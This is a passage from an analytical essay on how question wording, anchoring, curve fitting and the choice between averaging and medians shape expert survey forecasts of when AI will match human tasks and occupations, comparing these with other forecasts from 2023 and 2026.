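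### Supplying the value or supplying the probability

Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, tested two methods that closely resemble the survey's two formats. In one, they fixed the probability, using a wheel of fortune with part of its face coloured. Participants judged which was more likely, the wheel stopping on the colour or an unknown quantity lying below some value, and the value changed until the two seemed equally likely. In the other, the experimenters fixed the values and used participants' comparisons to determine the probabilities.

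Fixed values did slightly but consistently better. The answers were more accurate and precise, and more often rose in the right order. The method was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it. But this slight advantage is weak evidence about a twofold difference in dates. If either method had routinely doubled or halved people's estimates, the difference in accuracy would probably have been large.

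The formats differ more when people have to produce a range. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, asked 40 students about the populations of countries drawn at random from a list of 188. Twenty students produced ranges, such as the smallest range they were 75% certain contained Burma's population. Each produced 40 ranges at 50% certainty, 40 at 75% and 40 at 100%. The other twenty judged how likely each of those ranges was to contain the true figure.

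The students who produced ranges were significantly more overconfident than those who judged them (p = 0.004), though the judges' probabilities were still about 10 percentage points too high on average. When the judges then produced their own ranges, they became more overconfident than they had been when judging (p = 0.002). The same people therefore held two incompatible degrees of confidence. The AI survey could not check for this inconsistency. *Subjective probability intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) again found, in two later experiments, that the overconfidence almost disappeared when participants judged ranges instead of producing them.

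Hansson and colleagues explain this by how people use a few remembered examples. Someone asked about Burma's population might recall the populations of four other Asian countries. To judge how likely it is that Burma's population is between 25 and 60 million, they count how many of the four fall in that range. A proportion from a small sample is about right on average. To produce a range themselves, they treat the spread of the four countries as the spread of all Asian countries. But four countries will usually miss the extremes, and they may all be relatively large or relatively small. In the simulations, a range based on four examples had only a 34% chance of containing the answer when it should have had a 50% chance.

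For AI dates, this predicts that people given fixed probabilities will put their 10% and 90% dates too close together, but it doesn't predict that their 50% date will be too early. The survey's HLMI answers don't look much like this narrowing. In both formats, the median wait for a 50% chance was four times the wait for a 10% chance, so the whole curve moved. The FAOL answers are more likely to show narrowing, since 40, 70 and 100 years are suspiciously close together for something so remote.

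A larger and more recent comparison favours fixed probabilities by a different standard, which is whether the same people forecast well each time. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities that would soon be known, such as the dollar's closing value against the rouble on a given day. In the fixed-probability format, participants named values for probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. In the fixed-value format, they divided 100% among five ranges. Accuracy in the first survey correlated with accuracy in the last at 0.58 for fixed probabilities and 0.26 for fixed values.

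This makes fixed probabilities better for finding skilled forecasters, but it doesn't show that the average answer was closer to the truth. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring. In the researchers' simulations, scores for the fixed-values format were close together when the outcome was unsurprising, so good and bad forecasters looked alike. Fixed probabilities also confused some participants, who gave values that went down as the probability went up. The full paper, also called *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, reports that errors and signs of poor comprehension were more frequent in that format. David Budescu is an author of both this work and the 2008 comparison, so the difference between their results probably doesn't come from a dispute between rival research groups.

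An AI survey averages many people's answers, and there is little need to identify the skilled respondents, so the 2003 and 2008 results matter more here. But they don't provide a way to correct the dates from fixed-probabilities questions. In a reply printed in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron says that no mathematical fix for badly judged ranges will work consistently, but that some psychological fixes might help a lot.

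### The numbers in the question

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number at hand and adjust it too little. LeBoeuf and Shafir, in *The long and short of it*, found it even when people had just experienced the length, weight or loudness they were asked to reproduce. People who adjusted upwards from a small starting stimulus gave lower estimates than people who adjusted downwards from a large one. Nobody could have mistaken the starting stimulus for a better-informed person's forecast, so anchoring doesn't depend on trusting the anchor.

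The years are the obvious anchors in the fixed-years question. Respondents might assume the organisers chose 10, 20 and 40 years because HLMI will probably arrive in that span. In 2005, the decision researchers Fox and Clemen described a related habit in which people who divide probability among categories lean towards giving each an equal share. The three horizons divide the future into four periods, the last open-ended. Equal shares would give a 25% chance of HLMI within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 75% within 40.

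Those figures are very close to the fixed-probabilities group's beliefs (about 23%, 50% and 77%). Leaning towards equal shares would hardly have changed the answers of a researcher with those beliefs, yet the fixed-years group's answers were much lower. For FAOL, equal shares would mean a 75% chance within 50 years, but the median answer was 10%. Leaning towards equal shares should therefore have made the fixed-years group's dates for FAOL earlier than the fixed-probabilities group's. This explanation fits only the near milestones, such as retail salesperson, where the fixed-years group gave exactly 50% at 20 years and the other group expected the change sooner.

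The fixed-probabilities question asks when HLMI will be 90% likely, which may itself suggest to respondents that it eventually will be. A respondent who doubts this still has to give a number of years, whereas a doubter in the fixed-years group can answer 0%. This would make the fixed-probabilities dates earlier, as they are, and would have the largest effect for remote milestones. None of the experiments above tests this explanation.

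### Counting from today

The most promising anchor is the present, which neither question mentions. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments*, some people answered "How many days until...?" and others answered "On what date...?" When the length of time was uncertain, the people counting days consistently gave shorter estimates. LeBoeuf and Shafir attribute this to people starting from the present, counting forward unit by unit and stopping too soon.

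The survey's fixed-probabilities question begins "How many years until", the kind of wording that produced the shorter estimates. The fixed-years group doesn't have to count years, because the question supplies them, but its members may start from the chance that HLMI exists today, which is zero. If they imagine 20 more years of research and raise that zero by too little, the probability they give will be too low.

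Adjusting too little could explain the gap between the two formats. Respondents who estimate dates would give dates that are too early, while those who estimate probabilities would give probabilities that are too low, which imply later dates. This matches the direction of the effect for both near and remote milestones. It would also mean that the researchers' considered view places HLMI somewhere between 17 and 34 years ahead. However, LeBoeuf and Shafir studied estimates of time and distance, not probability, so only the explanation for the early dates has direct laboratory support.

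The survey could easily test the other half of the comparison by asking some of the fixed-probabilities group "In what year?" instead of "How many years until?" If counting from today matters, those respondents should give later dates. Müller and Bostrom's survey, which asked for a calendar year, produced an earlier date than AI Impacts' first round, but the two projects differed too much for this to be strong evidence against the prediction.

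Calendar dates also affect how people treat a wait that someone else has specified. *The Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* (Read, Frederick and colleagues, 2005) compared people's choices about money when they saw the date of a payment and when they saw the delay. People are more willing to wait for a larger reward when they see its date, according to the summary of the effect in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026). One explanation is that the same wait feels shorter when it is given as a date, although Bröder and Krauß think the earlier evidence for this came from flawed rating scales.

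If the explanation is right, "by 2043" feels nearer than "within 20 years", so people asked about 2043 should give HLMI a lower probability. This effect can't have caused the survey's 17-year gap, because both of its formats count years from the present, but it could distort a comparison between the survey and a source that asks about calendar years.

### Listing the parts

Neither anchoring on the supplied years nor counting from today obviously explains the gap between tasks and occupations, since respondents got the same two formats for both. The psychological theory closest to that gap is support theory (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), which proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For example, "death from an accident" covers the same deaths as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution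 or any other accident", but people generally judge the longer description more likely.

The theory gives each description an amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of an event H against its alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)].

The effect of listing parts depends on whether the list breaks down H or A. Suppose H has support of 2 and A has 8, so the judged probability of H is 20%. If listing the parts of H doubles its support to 4, the probability of H rises to 4/12, or 33%. If listing the parts of A instead raises A's support to 18, the probability of H falls to 2/20, or 10%.

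A single exception is enough to prevent FAOL by 2043, so a respondent who has just thought about surgeons, AI researchers and one occupation that is especially hard to automate has considered several ways it could fail to happen. That should lower the probability they give and make their date later, as in the survey. But a respondent could also read the list as a description of FAOL happening, with trucks driving themselves and machines operating on patients, which should raise the probability. Support theory doesn't predict which reading people will adopt, so its match with the survey is only modest evidence for the theory.

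Research on duration estimates makes the prediction even less certain. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* reports that splitting a task into parts changed people's estimates of how long it would take only when the parts were unusual. Naming unusual parts that came late in the task made the estimates shorter. An occupation that will be among the last automated comes late by definition and may well be unusual. However, the result may not transfer, because automating the economy is not much like a task that one person does from start to finish.

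Anchoring is a simpler possible explanation of the same gap. The people asked about FAOL had just given dates for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. If they worked forward from those dates, while the HLMI group worked forward from today, the FAOL dates would be much later.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger wording effect among the public. Its post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduces a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues on a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity. The project also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate was a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

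In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2), through death by lightning (1 in 300,000), to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 2% (1 in 50).

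The follow-up changed both the scale and the examples, and either could have affected the answers, so it doesn't show which one did. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. The same person may give odds of 1 in a million or lower after seeing the odds for lightning listed as 1 in 300,000.

Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be somewhat less easily swayed, because they know the subject and have quantitative training. They also note that the researchers in their survey who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If high answers came from inexperience with small probabilities, those who had thought more about the risk should have given lower ones. This argument is not very strong, because people who already fear AI are more likely to spend time thinking about its risks.

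Their survey also asked researchers three differently worded questions about extinction, and the median answers were all 5% or 10%. This suggests that small changes of wording matter little, but all three questions asked for percentages, so they don't test a change of format. Partial protection from training might also be too little, because removing half of the roughly six orders of magnitude would still leave estimates differing by a factor of several hundred.

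A better reason to doubt that an effect this large distorts the survey's dates is that a 50% date depends on probabilities in the middle of the scale, where "50%" and "1 in 2" are equally familiar. Someone who gives HLMI an even chance within 20 years seems unlikely to lower that to one in a million after reading a list of rare accidents. Answers near zero, such as the median of 0% for FAOL within 10 years, are more likely to be affected.

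### Direction, size and expertise

| Mechanism | Fixed years compared with fixed probabilities | FAOL compared with HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| *Survey result, 2023* | *Later (34 years against 17, for HLMI)* | *Later (93 years against 24)* |
| Producing ranges that are too narrow | No shift in the 50% date | No clear prediction |
| Leaning on the supplied years | Later for near milestones, little change for HLMI, earlier for FAOL | No clear prediction |
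| Counting from today and adjusting too little | Later | No clear prediction |
| Starting from the date for a late occupation | No clear prediction | Later |
| Listing parts (support theory) | No clear prediction | Later if the list suggests ways to fail, earlier if it suggests success |

Counting from today is the best available explanation of the format effect, and the preceding occupations are the best laboratory-based explanation of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The size of the effects is harder to explain. The fixed-years group gave HLMI a 30% chance by 2043 but gave FAOL only 2%. To produce that gap, the preceding occupations would have to lower the ratio of support for the event to support for its alternative from 3:7 to 1:49, a 21-fold drop. Five occupations seem unlikely to have that large an effect unless respondents also understood HLMI and FAOL differently.

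Expertise in AI should protect people from format effects less than one might hope. The survey respondents were AI researchers, and their predicted wait for HLMI was still twice as long in one format as in the other. Hansson and colleagues note that experts are often better calibrated, which fits their account because experts have more examples to draw on. A doctor who estimates a recovery time has hundreds of earlier patients in mind, but no AI researcher has seen HLMI arrive. Quantitative training would help someone notice that the two formats ask for points on the same curve, but each respondent saw only one format.

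A settled forecast might protect experts from the effects of question format better than general expertise does. In the survey, 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. That would be about 130 of the people who answered on HLMI, or roughly 65 in each format, and their answers are in the published data. If the predicted wait for HLMI also doubled between formats in this group, it would be hard to attribute the format effect to people inventing a forecast on the spot.

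## How survey answers become a single date

The best-known result of the 2023 survey, an even chance of HLMI by 2047, comes from combining 1,714 sets of answers into one curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three year-probability pairs, then averaged the curves. Both steps involve choices that respondents knew nothing about, but the second affects the result far more.

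### Fitting a curve to three answers

Respondents typed numbers into boxes and never saw the curves that analysts drew from those numbers. *2022 ai expert survey results*, a post on the previous round, calls these curves "attempted reconstructions" of people's probabilities. Some reconstruction is unavoidable because the two formats sample different points, and analysts must fill in the rest of each curve before they can combine the answers.

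Grace and colleagues used gamma curves, which start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine each curve. When the shape is 2 and the scale is θ years, the chance that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ).

Ada, from the earlier example, gave her invention a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 15 and 90% within 55. With θ = 8.9, the formula gives 11% after 5 years and 50% after 15, close to her answers. After 55 years it gives 98.5%, which reduces the chance that the invention still doesn't exist from her 10% to about 1.5%. A different shape and scale would move the error elsewhere, but a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three points.

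The fitting rule determines how the error is spread across a respondent's answers. Grace and colleagues minimised the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, which counts an 8.5-point error the same at 90% as at 50%. Adamczewski objects that an error near certainty changes a forecast much more. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied the respondent's odds by 777. He prefers log loss, which penalises such errors more heavily. Under log loss, the error in Ada's last answer would count as about seven times as bad as an equal error at 50%.

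Adamczewski informally estimates that the squared-error rule fits more than 15% of the responses extremely badly. Yet the pooled curve hardly moved when he changed the rule, or when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. He developed the flexible curves himself and they belong to a paid service, so he had no obvious motive to play down their effect. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. One reason may be that the worst errors in his examples were at the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% answer.

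This is reassuring about HLMI but less so about FAOL, because many of the fixed-years group's 50% dates for FAOL lie beyond the last horizon in the question. Different smooth curves may extend those answers similarly and all be wrong about what the respondents believe. Every gamma curve also eventually reaches practically 100%, so it can't represent the belief that FAOL will probably never happen.

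### Averaging probabilities or taking the median

Averaging Ada's and Ben's probabilities year by year gave a 50% date of 2045. The median of their own 50% dates, 2035 and 2050, is halfway between them, in 2042 or 2043.

With only two people, the median date is the average of their two dates. It behaves differently once a third person, Carla, gives the invention a 5% chance within 40 years. Ada gives it 75% by then and Ben 70%, so the three probabilities average 50% and the pooled date is 2060. The median is the middle date, Ben's 2050. Lowering Carla's 5% to zero would make the pooled date even later but wouldn't change the median.

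Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities. Adamczewski compared this average with the median for HLMI, FAOL and the four named occupations, and found the same pattern each time. The average is higher than the median in the early years, because a few people who expect the milestone soon pull it up, and lower in later years, because the sceptics pull it down. The median curve is therefore steeper, which makes the forecast look more certain.

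The difference is greatest for FAOL. By 2080 and 2100, the respondents' fitted curves form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average close to 50% matches few people's views. The median also has a weakness here, because it can jump from low to high when a few people cross the middle.

Adamczewski considered other ways of pooling, but most failed on this data. Averaging years gives absurdly distant dates because nothing limits how large an answer can be. Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities than a plain average does. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the plain average is about 5% and the geometric method gives about 1%. But a single forecast of 0% makes the result 0%, and many respondents answered 0%. Capping extreme forecasts avoids this, and he found that the plain average roughly matched the geometric method when forecasts below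 10% were raised to 10% and those above 90% were lowered to 90%. He thinks capping at those limits discards too much information, especially as half the respondents had been asked for dates at those two probabilities.

He chose the median mainly for convenience, because it gives the same curve whether analysts pool years or probabilities. He rates the effect of this choice on the numbers as high, but his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low".

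### Where 2073 comes from

Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. More than twice as many people had answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two milestones equal weight. The table shows his result beside those from the original method, which he reran separately for each milestone.

| Milestone | Pooling method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
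|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 illustrates how averaging works. If a fifth of the respondents have curves that stay near zero for centuries, the average can't pass 80% until some of those curves rise, however sure everyone else is. The date therefore doesn't mean that respondents believe the last jobs will survive for another eight centuries.

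His FAOL date of 2110 is six years earlier than the published 2116, although he lists the same curve family, fitting rule and pooling method. He doesn't explain the gap, but a small computational difference is a likely cause. He wrote his code from scratch because the old analysis worked only if someone ran its parts by hand in an undocumented order. Between 2051 and 2110 the FAOL curve rises by about half a percentage point a year, so a change of three points or less could move the date by six years.

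The merged forecast changes both the milestone and the pooling method. To separate the two effects roughly, one can draw straight lines between the dates in the table's other rows and average the two curves. This gives a merged 50% date of about 2080, so the move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from including FAOL. Using the median instead of the average matters more at the ends of the curve. The averaged forecast would reach 20% in about 2037 instead of 2048, and would be at only 65% in 2110, when the median forecast has already passed 80%.

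The choice between average and median barely affects the merged 50% date, but it largely determines how wide the forecast is. Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of the 50% date, which is sensible because a single year hides the uncertainty. But those two dates depend most on the choice between average and median, which is the choice he is least confident about.

### What the confidence band measures

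The published HLMI curve has a thin band around it, marked as a 95% confidence interval. Analysts can compute such a band by randomly drawing 1,714 replies from the original 1,714, allowing repeats, and recalculating the average curve. They do this many times and mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The band shows how much the average would vary if different researchers, randomly chosen from the same population, had answered the same questions.

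With this many replies, the average can't vary much. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points. The 95% margin for an average of n answers is then at most

1.96 × 50 / √n,

which for 1,714 answers is 2.4 points in either direction. Ten times as many respondents would reduce it to less than one point.

Neither number includes the effect of wording. Every new sample contains about as many fixed-years answers as the original, so the format shifts all the recalculated curves alike and doesn't widen the band. The published HLMI curve combines both formats. The fixed-probabilities group's pooled curve reaches 50% at 17 years, so at 20 years it is above 50%, while the fixed-years group's answers average 34.7%. The combined curve at 20 years is at least 7 points from each, and its margin of error is at most 2.4 points, so its 95% band almost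 certainly contains neither group's average.

If the organisers had used only one format, they would have published either 2040 or 2057, with a similarly narrow band. The 2047 date depends on splitting respondents evenly between the formats, a reasonable design choice but one unrelated to AI.

In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts describes using several framings as a way to mitigate the inconsistency of experts' answers. This is partly right, because a combined date can't be further from the truth than the worse of the two dates it combines. But if both formats make people answer too early, or both too late, the combined date will be wrong in the same direction, and the band won't show this error.

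Readers can also mistake the band for the range of opinion among researchers. Adamczewski suspects that some casual readers do, though he notes that Grace and colleagues interpret it correctly. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. His own chart instead shades the middle half of respondents, whose probabilities run from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Some of that spread comes from differences in wording, since he combines all versions of the question. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

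### The dispute over merging the two milestones

Adamczewski's main argument for merging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is practical. Most readers will remember one number even if the survey reports two, and they can then pick the one that suits them. He also thinks the two definitions are close enough to count as two framings of one question. Grace and colleagues already merge the two question formats, so anyone who objects to merging in principle would have to publish four forecasts to be consistent, one for each combination of milestone and format.

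That last argument is weaker than it looks. The two formats use the same definition, so their answers are about the same event even when they conflict. But it is uncertain whether respondents understood HLMI and FAOL as the same event. If they didn't, averaging the HLMI and FAOL answers gives a date that forecasts neither event.

The merged forecast is also hard to describe. Adamczewski suggests saying that experts forecast when it will be feasible to automate "all tasks or occupations", but the survey had no question about that. The date should be no later than the earlier forecast if automating either one is enough, and no earlier than the later forecast if both are required. A date between the two makes sense only if the two milestones are the same event and the respondents' errors partly cancel out.

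Even then, someone has to choose the weights. Weighting the two questions equally assumes they are equally trustworthy, and nothing in the survey shows that they are. Counting every reply once would give the HLMI question 69% of the weight and, by the same straight-line estimate as before, move the merged average from about 2080 to about 2067.

Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that merging is an improvement, and he wants the separate results to remain available. The survey's organisers recommended his report in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* in December 2024, but they still report two separate dates, both in Grace and colleagues' 2025 article and, for the 2024 round, in Portfolio.

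The merged date, 2073, is best understood as a summary of the respondents' answers, and a fairer one than 2047 alone. The same survey produced both the published HLMI result, an even chance by 2047, and one of Adamczewski's recommended summaries, in which automation is *unlikely* by 2048, with a 20% chance. As a forecast of a definite event, though, 2073 is worse than either date it replaces, because nobody can say exactly what is supposed to happen by then.

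### Which date people quote

Adamczewski found some evidence for his worry about selective quotation. He looked at the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of works citing the 2024 preprint of the survey paper. Only seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

The sample is only seven articles, and they were taken from Google Scholar's ranking, not chosen at random. Even with random selection, the true share of articles giving only the HLMI date could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. The direction of the preference is more certain than its size. If a coin toss had decided the date in each of the six articles that gave only one, all six would have given the HLMI date only about once in 64 tries.

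People may prefer the HLMI date because the survey paper's abstract gives it first and more than twice as many respondents answered that question, not because they want an early date. Readers who see only 2047 can't tell that the survey also produced a much later date, so they may give too much weight to how close 2047 is to other forecasts.

Giving both dates doesn't always solve the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2047 and then 2116, but says the later milestone "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's definition excludes adoption. A reader who trusts this description will conclude that researchers expect capable machines by mid-century and a slow rollout afterwards, and will see no conflict between the dates.

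The choice of date also affects how fast expectations appear to be changing. Portfolio uses only HLMI when it describes how the expected wait has shrunk since 2016, from 45 years to 18, a fall of 60%. Over the same four rounds, the wait for FAOL fell by 38%, from 120 years to 74.

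## The spread between forecasting methods

In 2023, the survey's HLMI date was 2040 or 2057, depending only on the question format. Similar researchers answered both versions. The 17-year gap is almost as wide as the 21-year range, from 2039 to 2060, that Grace and colleagues found among other forecasts based on judgement. Those forecasts came from a forecasting platform, a team of expert forecasters and two AI safety researchers.

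### Forecasts available in 2023

Grace and colleagues took the other dates from a 2023 review by Wynroe and colleagues, which also covered several models. Biological anchors is a compute model that uses the brain as its reference point. The whole-brain-emulation forecast is about copying a brain in software. Semi-informative priors uses base rates, and the insight-based model estimates how long the field will take to make the discoveries it still needs.

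| Method | Year made | Target | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | by 2023 | General or transformative AI | 2052 | 29 |
| Whole brain emulation | by 2023 | General or transformative AI | 2064 | 41 |
| Semi-informative priors | by 2023 | General or transformative AI | after 2100 | over 77 |
| Insight-based model | by 2023 | General or transformative AI | after 3000 | over 977 |
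| Karnofsky's judgement | 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 | 39 |
| Cotra's judgement | 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | 18 |
| Metaculus | 2023 | General AI | 2039 | 16 |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group | 2023 | General AI | 2043 | 20 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | FAOL | 2116 | 93 |

The table counts the models' waits from the year of the review, so the older models' actual waits were slightly longer than shown. This doesn't change the main result, which is that the models' predicted dates don't even fall in the same century. The longest wait is more than thirty times the shortest, a far bigger gap than any change of wording produced in the survey.

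The judgement-based forecasts are much closer together. With the survey's HLMI date included and Karnofsky's forecast left out, the waits range from 16 to 24 years. Grace and colleagues suggest that people who forecast by judgement may have rejected the models' methods, chosen different inputs or paid more attention to recent progress. They also point out that AI could transform the economy without being general, so some of these dates are for different events.

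### Forecasts available in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, now produces the most frequently revised dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave dates for an "Automated Coder". A company has one when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

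In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved on to a harder milestone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecasting when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive. This is roughly the point where a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. All of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

The same group helped run a public forecasting contest in 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median entrant expected HLMI in 2030. The contest used the name of the AI Impacts milestone but defined HLMI as AI being better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which leaves out physical work.

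The table lists these dates alongside those from the 2024 AI Impacts round, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 update and Metaculus's list of AGI questions as of late July 2026.

| Source | Date made | Exact target | Condition | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | HLMI | Undisturbed science (as worded in 2023) | 2042 | 18 |
| AI Impacts | Dec 2024 | FAOL | None stated | 2098 | 74 |
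| AI Futures Project contest | 2025 | Better than humans at every cognitive task | None stated | 2030 | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Same as the experts | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 21 |
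| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | None stated | Aug 2028 | 2.1 |
| Metaculus | Jul 2026 | First general AI system | None stated | Oct 2032 | 6.2 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Progress as fast as technically feasible | Nov 2027, Jan 2029, Jan 2030 | 1.3, 2.4, 3.4 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | During 2027 | about 1 or less |

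The longest wait in this table is more than fifty times the shortest. Nobody would expect human coding jobs at one company to end at the same time as every occupation is automated, so most of that spread is weak evidence about whether the methods disagree.

The November dates depend heavily on a report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Lifland and colleagues call it the biggest single influence on their new forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted their most important evidence before publication. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the evidence that changed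 the forecast.

Some readers of the METR report changed their forecasts less than others. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He quotes Lifland as saying that he moved his own forecast for that milestone from about 2030 to 2027.

### What a condition does to a date

The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. On that assumption, experts see an even chance that it arrives by 2050. A date calculated this way can't be later than 2100, however sceptical the respondents are. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that AGI would arrive by 2100, where arrival means that most panellists would agree it existed.

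An 80% chance that the condition is met and a 50% conditional chance by 2050 together imply about a 40% unconditional chance by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). A straight line from 50% in 2050 to 100% in 2100 reaches that level in about 2062. The true date is probably a little earlier, since these curves tend to flatten as they rise. Combining medians this way is rough, but removing the condition could delay the 50% date by up to about twelve years.

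The same condition would have changed the AI Impacts results far more. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, the averaged FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051 and 50% in 2110, which puts it at about 45% in 2100 by straight-line interpolation. The curve reaches half of that 45% in about 2056, which would be the FAOL date if the survey had asked only about arrivals before 2100. The HLMI date would move from 2047 to about 2040.

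The gap between tasks and occupations would then be 16 years instead of 63, without any respondent having changed their mind. The condition discards the futures in which a milestone comes after 2100 or never comes, and the FAOL group put much more weight on those. For the same reason, the institute's date can't show that asking about occupations has stopped producing very late answers, even though its definition refers to occupations.

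### Comparing the gaps as ratios

Differences in years exaggerate disagreement about remote milestones, so the table below divides the longer wait by the shorter one.

| Comparison | Waits in years | Ratio | Same target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities and fixed years, HLMI, 2023 | 17 and 34 | 2.0 | Yes |
| HLMI and FAOL, 2023 | 24 and 93 | 3.9 | Disputed |
| Metaculus's general AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | 6.2 and 24 | 3.9 | No |
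| Metaculus's weakly general and general AI, 2026 | 2.1 and 6.2 | 3.0 | No |
| The institute's superforecasters and experts, 2026 | 21 and 24 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland on the Automated Coder, August 2026 | 1.3 and 3.4 | 2.7 | Yes |

The dates from Metaculus and the institute's experts differ by a factor of four, which is proportionally as large as the gap between the survey's task and occupation questions. This doesn't show that choosing a different method matters about as much as changing "tasks" to "occupations", because Metaculus and the institute also have different respondents and different targets, and only the institute's date has the 2100 condition. The institute's definition is broader than a set of tests because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, but it doesn't require robotics, which Metaculus's stronger question includes. Nobody knows how much of the gap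 would remain if both groups answered the same question.

The format effect is smaller but much better established, because respondents were randomly assigned to a version of the question. It has also appeared outside the AI Impacts surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the report by Baobao Zhang and colleagues on their 2019 survey, found that respondents given fixed probabilities predicted waits 57% shorter than those given fixed years. The fixed-years wait was therefore about 2.3 times as long, compared with 2.0 times in 2023. The 2019 figure comes from a regression, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but it suggests that the effect was proportionally similar in both years.

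Zhang and colleagues also tested whether respondents' backgrounds explained their predicted dates. In an analysis that left out features of the survey itself, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates predicted waits 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. Once the analysis included those features alongside respondents' backgrounds, question format was the only significant predictor.

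In the same month, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the same event from much the same evidence, yet one expected it to take nearly three times as long as the other did. This disagreement differs in kind from the format effect, because two individuals can easily differ that much, while the format effect remained after averaging over hundreds of people.

However, ratios can mislead when waits are very short. In November, the simple extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to simulated histories that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. The longest of these waits is about six times the shortest, but all the dates fall within a year and a half. They agree closely enough for someone planning the next decade, but not for someone deciding what to do before the spring.

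### A vote is not a probability

Question wording has also caused problems for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In 2025 the institute gave panellists three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), raised two objections.

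One concern was that the slow scenario was already ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. Respondents had no option for less progress, so the descriptions might have led them to treat this scenario as the minimum. The post's author later added that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect comparable robots until mid-2032.

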